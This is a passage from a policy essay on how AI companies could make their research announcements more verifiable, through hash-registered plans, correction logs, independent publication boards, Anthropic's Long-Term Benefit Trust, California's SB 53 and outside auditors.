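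| Plans registered in advance | Selective publication | Meta's 2020 election study | Less freedom to change course |
| Statement of shareholdings | Early announcement, by making it easier to detect | Journal papers, but not company blogs | Privacy |
| Public log of corrections | Overstated claim, early announcement | Anthropic, for changes to its safety policy | Evidence for lawsuits |
| Independent publication board | All four | None among the companies discussed here, as far as is publicly known | Less control for managers |

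The right outside check depends on the claim. For Anthropic's enzyme, confirming the repeats is quick, asking a few specialists whether they had seen them before would take days, and finding out what the enzyme does could take many months. Anthropic could have announced the repeats after the first two checks and waited for the third before suggesting that the enzyme might be a programmable tool. In mathematics, a proof written in Lean allows most of the checking to be done in hours.

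The company should also name everyone it asked for comment and publish all their answers, or it will publish only the favorable ones. The evidence for this remedy is much weaker than the evidence for trial registration and consists mainly of cases, such as the contrast between Anthropic's August protein study and its September enzyme announcement.

**Data, prompts and logs.** Complete logs would settle how autonomous Claude was in the enzyme search, but few people would read them. The search's 215.6 million tokens come to about 160 million words, at roughly three quarters of a word per token, and would take one person more than five years to read full-time. A much shorter list of everything people typed, with times, would show how much guidance the agents received. Anthropic could publish it with any dangerous biology removed.

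Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the list was complete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Meta programme that gave academics data on Facebook users. After the academics had produced several papers, it emerged that the data lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. There was no sign that Meta had left them out deliberately, but the researchers had no independent way to check the data. An inspector with access to the original records could check. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have such access to data on AI systems in use, but think companies will need legal protection first, because the data could expose them to lawsuits.

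**Registered plans.** A company that doesn't want competitors to read its plan can register it without revealing it. The company runs the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string with the date. Nobody can feasibly recover the plan from the string. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the string won't match if the company has changed even one character.

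The company also has to number its strings and promise to open all of them by a set date. Otherwise it could register twenty plans and open only the two that worked. If it broke that promise, the numbering would let readers see that eighteen were missing.

Meta's election research shows how a company can get around a registered plan. One of the studies disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. It later emerged that during the research Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced how much harmful content users saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution.

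An AI company could also run an experiment privately, see the result, and only then register the experiment. This is much easier for AI companies than for drug companies, because Anthropic could repeat a 21-hour database search over a weekend, while a drug company could hardly repeat a five-year trial in secret. Registration is therefore weak protection for computer searches unless outsiders set the task, as mathematicians did in First Proof.

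Registration also can't cover surprises, such as the repeats Claude noticed during an unplanned detour. But to make a failure as visible as a success, Anthropic could now register the follow-up, stating which experiment would show that the enzyme is active and when it will report the result.

**Corrections.** When Kevin Weil's claim about ten Erdős problems turned out to be false, he deleted the post. A permanent log would have shown the original claim, the correction and both dates. Anthropic already keeps such a record for its safety policy, with dated entries for even minor edits, so a log for its science posts would take little extra work. A company that corrects itself quickly is harder to accuse of deceiving people, and quietly deleting a claim looks worse in court than correcting it, though lawyers may object that a correction helps investors prove the first version was wrong.

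A company could give publication decisions to a board whose members serve fixed terms, hold no shares, and take no instructions from the finance or communications departments. Researchers would submit papers directly to the board. To prevent share sales from influencing when papers are released, the board could use a fixed schedule, such as releasing each paper on the second Tuesday after approval. Once a year it would publish how many papers it had received, approved, delayed and refused.

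OpenAI has nearly the opposite arrangement for economics, since its chief economist reportedly answers to the head of global affairs. A board that counted refused papers would have made Tom Cunningham's complaint much easier to check, though there is no direct evidence that such boards work. Managers would insist on a veto to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information private, so the board should count vetoes too.

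### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks suited to this work. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that holds the company to its mission, and its trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. According to the prospectus, Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", and they can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

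The Trust's documented power over publication concerns safety. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. The board and the Trust must both approve a report if it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that the model adds little risk to what already exists, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That version of the policy also required an outside review if the model was "highly capable" and the report was "significantly redacted", but Anthropic decided whether the redactions were significant.

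On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has separate sections on redactions, selecting reviewers and the access reviewers get. Anthropic could use the same procedure, with few changes, to review a major scientific claim.

None of these powers currently covers the publication of scientific results. The Trust can also receive advance notice of certain key board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), but a blog post about biology is unlikely to need a board vote. The Trust may have other powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) said in early October, before the prospectus came out, that the agreement governing the Trust was not public.

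The Trust's indirect power is greater, because the directors it elects could vote to create a publication board. In October those directors included Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, who knows trial registration from the side of a company that has to do it. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. If so, it might be better suited to overseeing honest publication than to judging whether a model is too dangerous.

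### SB 53 and the outside auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a law against misleading claims by AI companies. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not misstate how well they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

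"Catastrophic" here covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as through a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. A company could in principle break the law by exaggerating such a risk to impress investors, as it could by playing the risk down. But if Yann LeCun was right that Anthropic had deluded itself about Mythos, Anthropic could plead good faith.

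A large developer that violates SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. A penalty of that size, used as the legal bill *f* in the earlier inequality, would hardly affect a decision worth $1 billion to the owners, although the bad publicity might.

The plan to use auditors comes from the voluntary White House accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose their auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

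Neither measure covers ordinary discovery claims. SB 53 does not apply to the claims that Claude found an enzyme by itself, that Microsoft's system beats doctors fourfold, or that GPT-5 solved ten open problems, because none of these concerns a catastrophe. Safety auditors would have no obvious reason to examine them either, and Microsoft is not among the six companies. But an auditor who already has access to a company's internal records could check a claim about autonomy with little extra work. The January standards could include this check, at least for claims that a company also makes to investors.

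### Delay, leaks and rivals

One reasonable objection companies have to waiting is that delay harms science, because others can't build on a result they haven't seen. This is a good argument for publishing a preprint immediately, but not for promoting it the same day with a press release, a video and a post by an executive. A company could release the paper and data at once and hold the publicity until outsiders have checked the main claim.

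Delay does the most damage when people could act on the result. Kaplan and Irvin cite an analysis estimating that the Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormone treatment, which found harm to the heart, returned about $140 for every dollar spent on it. But that finding was bad news about a common treatment, and companies seldom rush to publish bad news about their own products. A rule against hasty publicity should exempt warnings, so that companies can immediately tell people at risk about a dangerous software flaw or side effect.

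Leaks are a more practical problem, because a company that expects its news to leak may prefer to announce it first, as Anthropic perhaps did after TechCrunch revealed its biology laboratory. But a company doesn't have to make its full claim in response to a leak. If reporters had asked about the enzyme, Anthropic could have said that specialists were still checking the work.

The fear that a rival will publish first is harder to address. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, so either company would have lost the lead by waiting even a week. A hash would help here too, because a company that publishes a hash of its proof on the day it finishes can later show that it had the proof by then. Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist, could have done the same when his team noticed the repeats in the phage DNA.

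A hash would not earn scientific credit, though, because it reveals nothing that others can use. Some journals have become more lenient about who was first. Since 2018, PLOS Biology has been willing to consider papers from researchers whose competitors published similar results up to six months earlier. This helps academics who need a publication, but it would do little for a company that wants customers and investors to see that it was first.

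The companies could agree to wait before announcing results, but any of them could gain by going first, as OpenAI did with its Olympiad score. First Proof's organisers ran the models themselves in their second round, which is a better solution because a company can't announce a score early if someone else does the marking. This works for tests, where an outsider can set the questions, but not for discoveries that only the company knows about.
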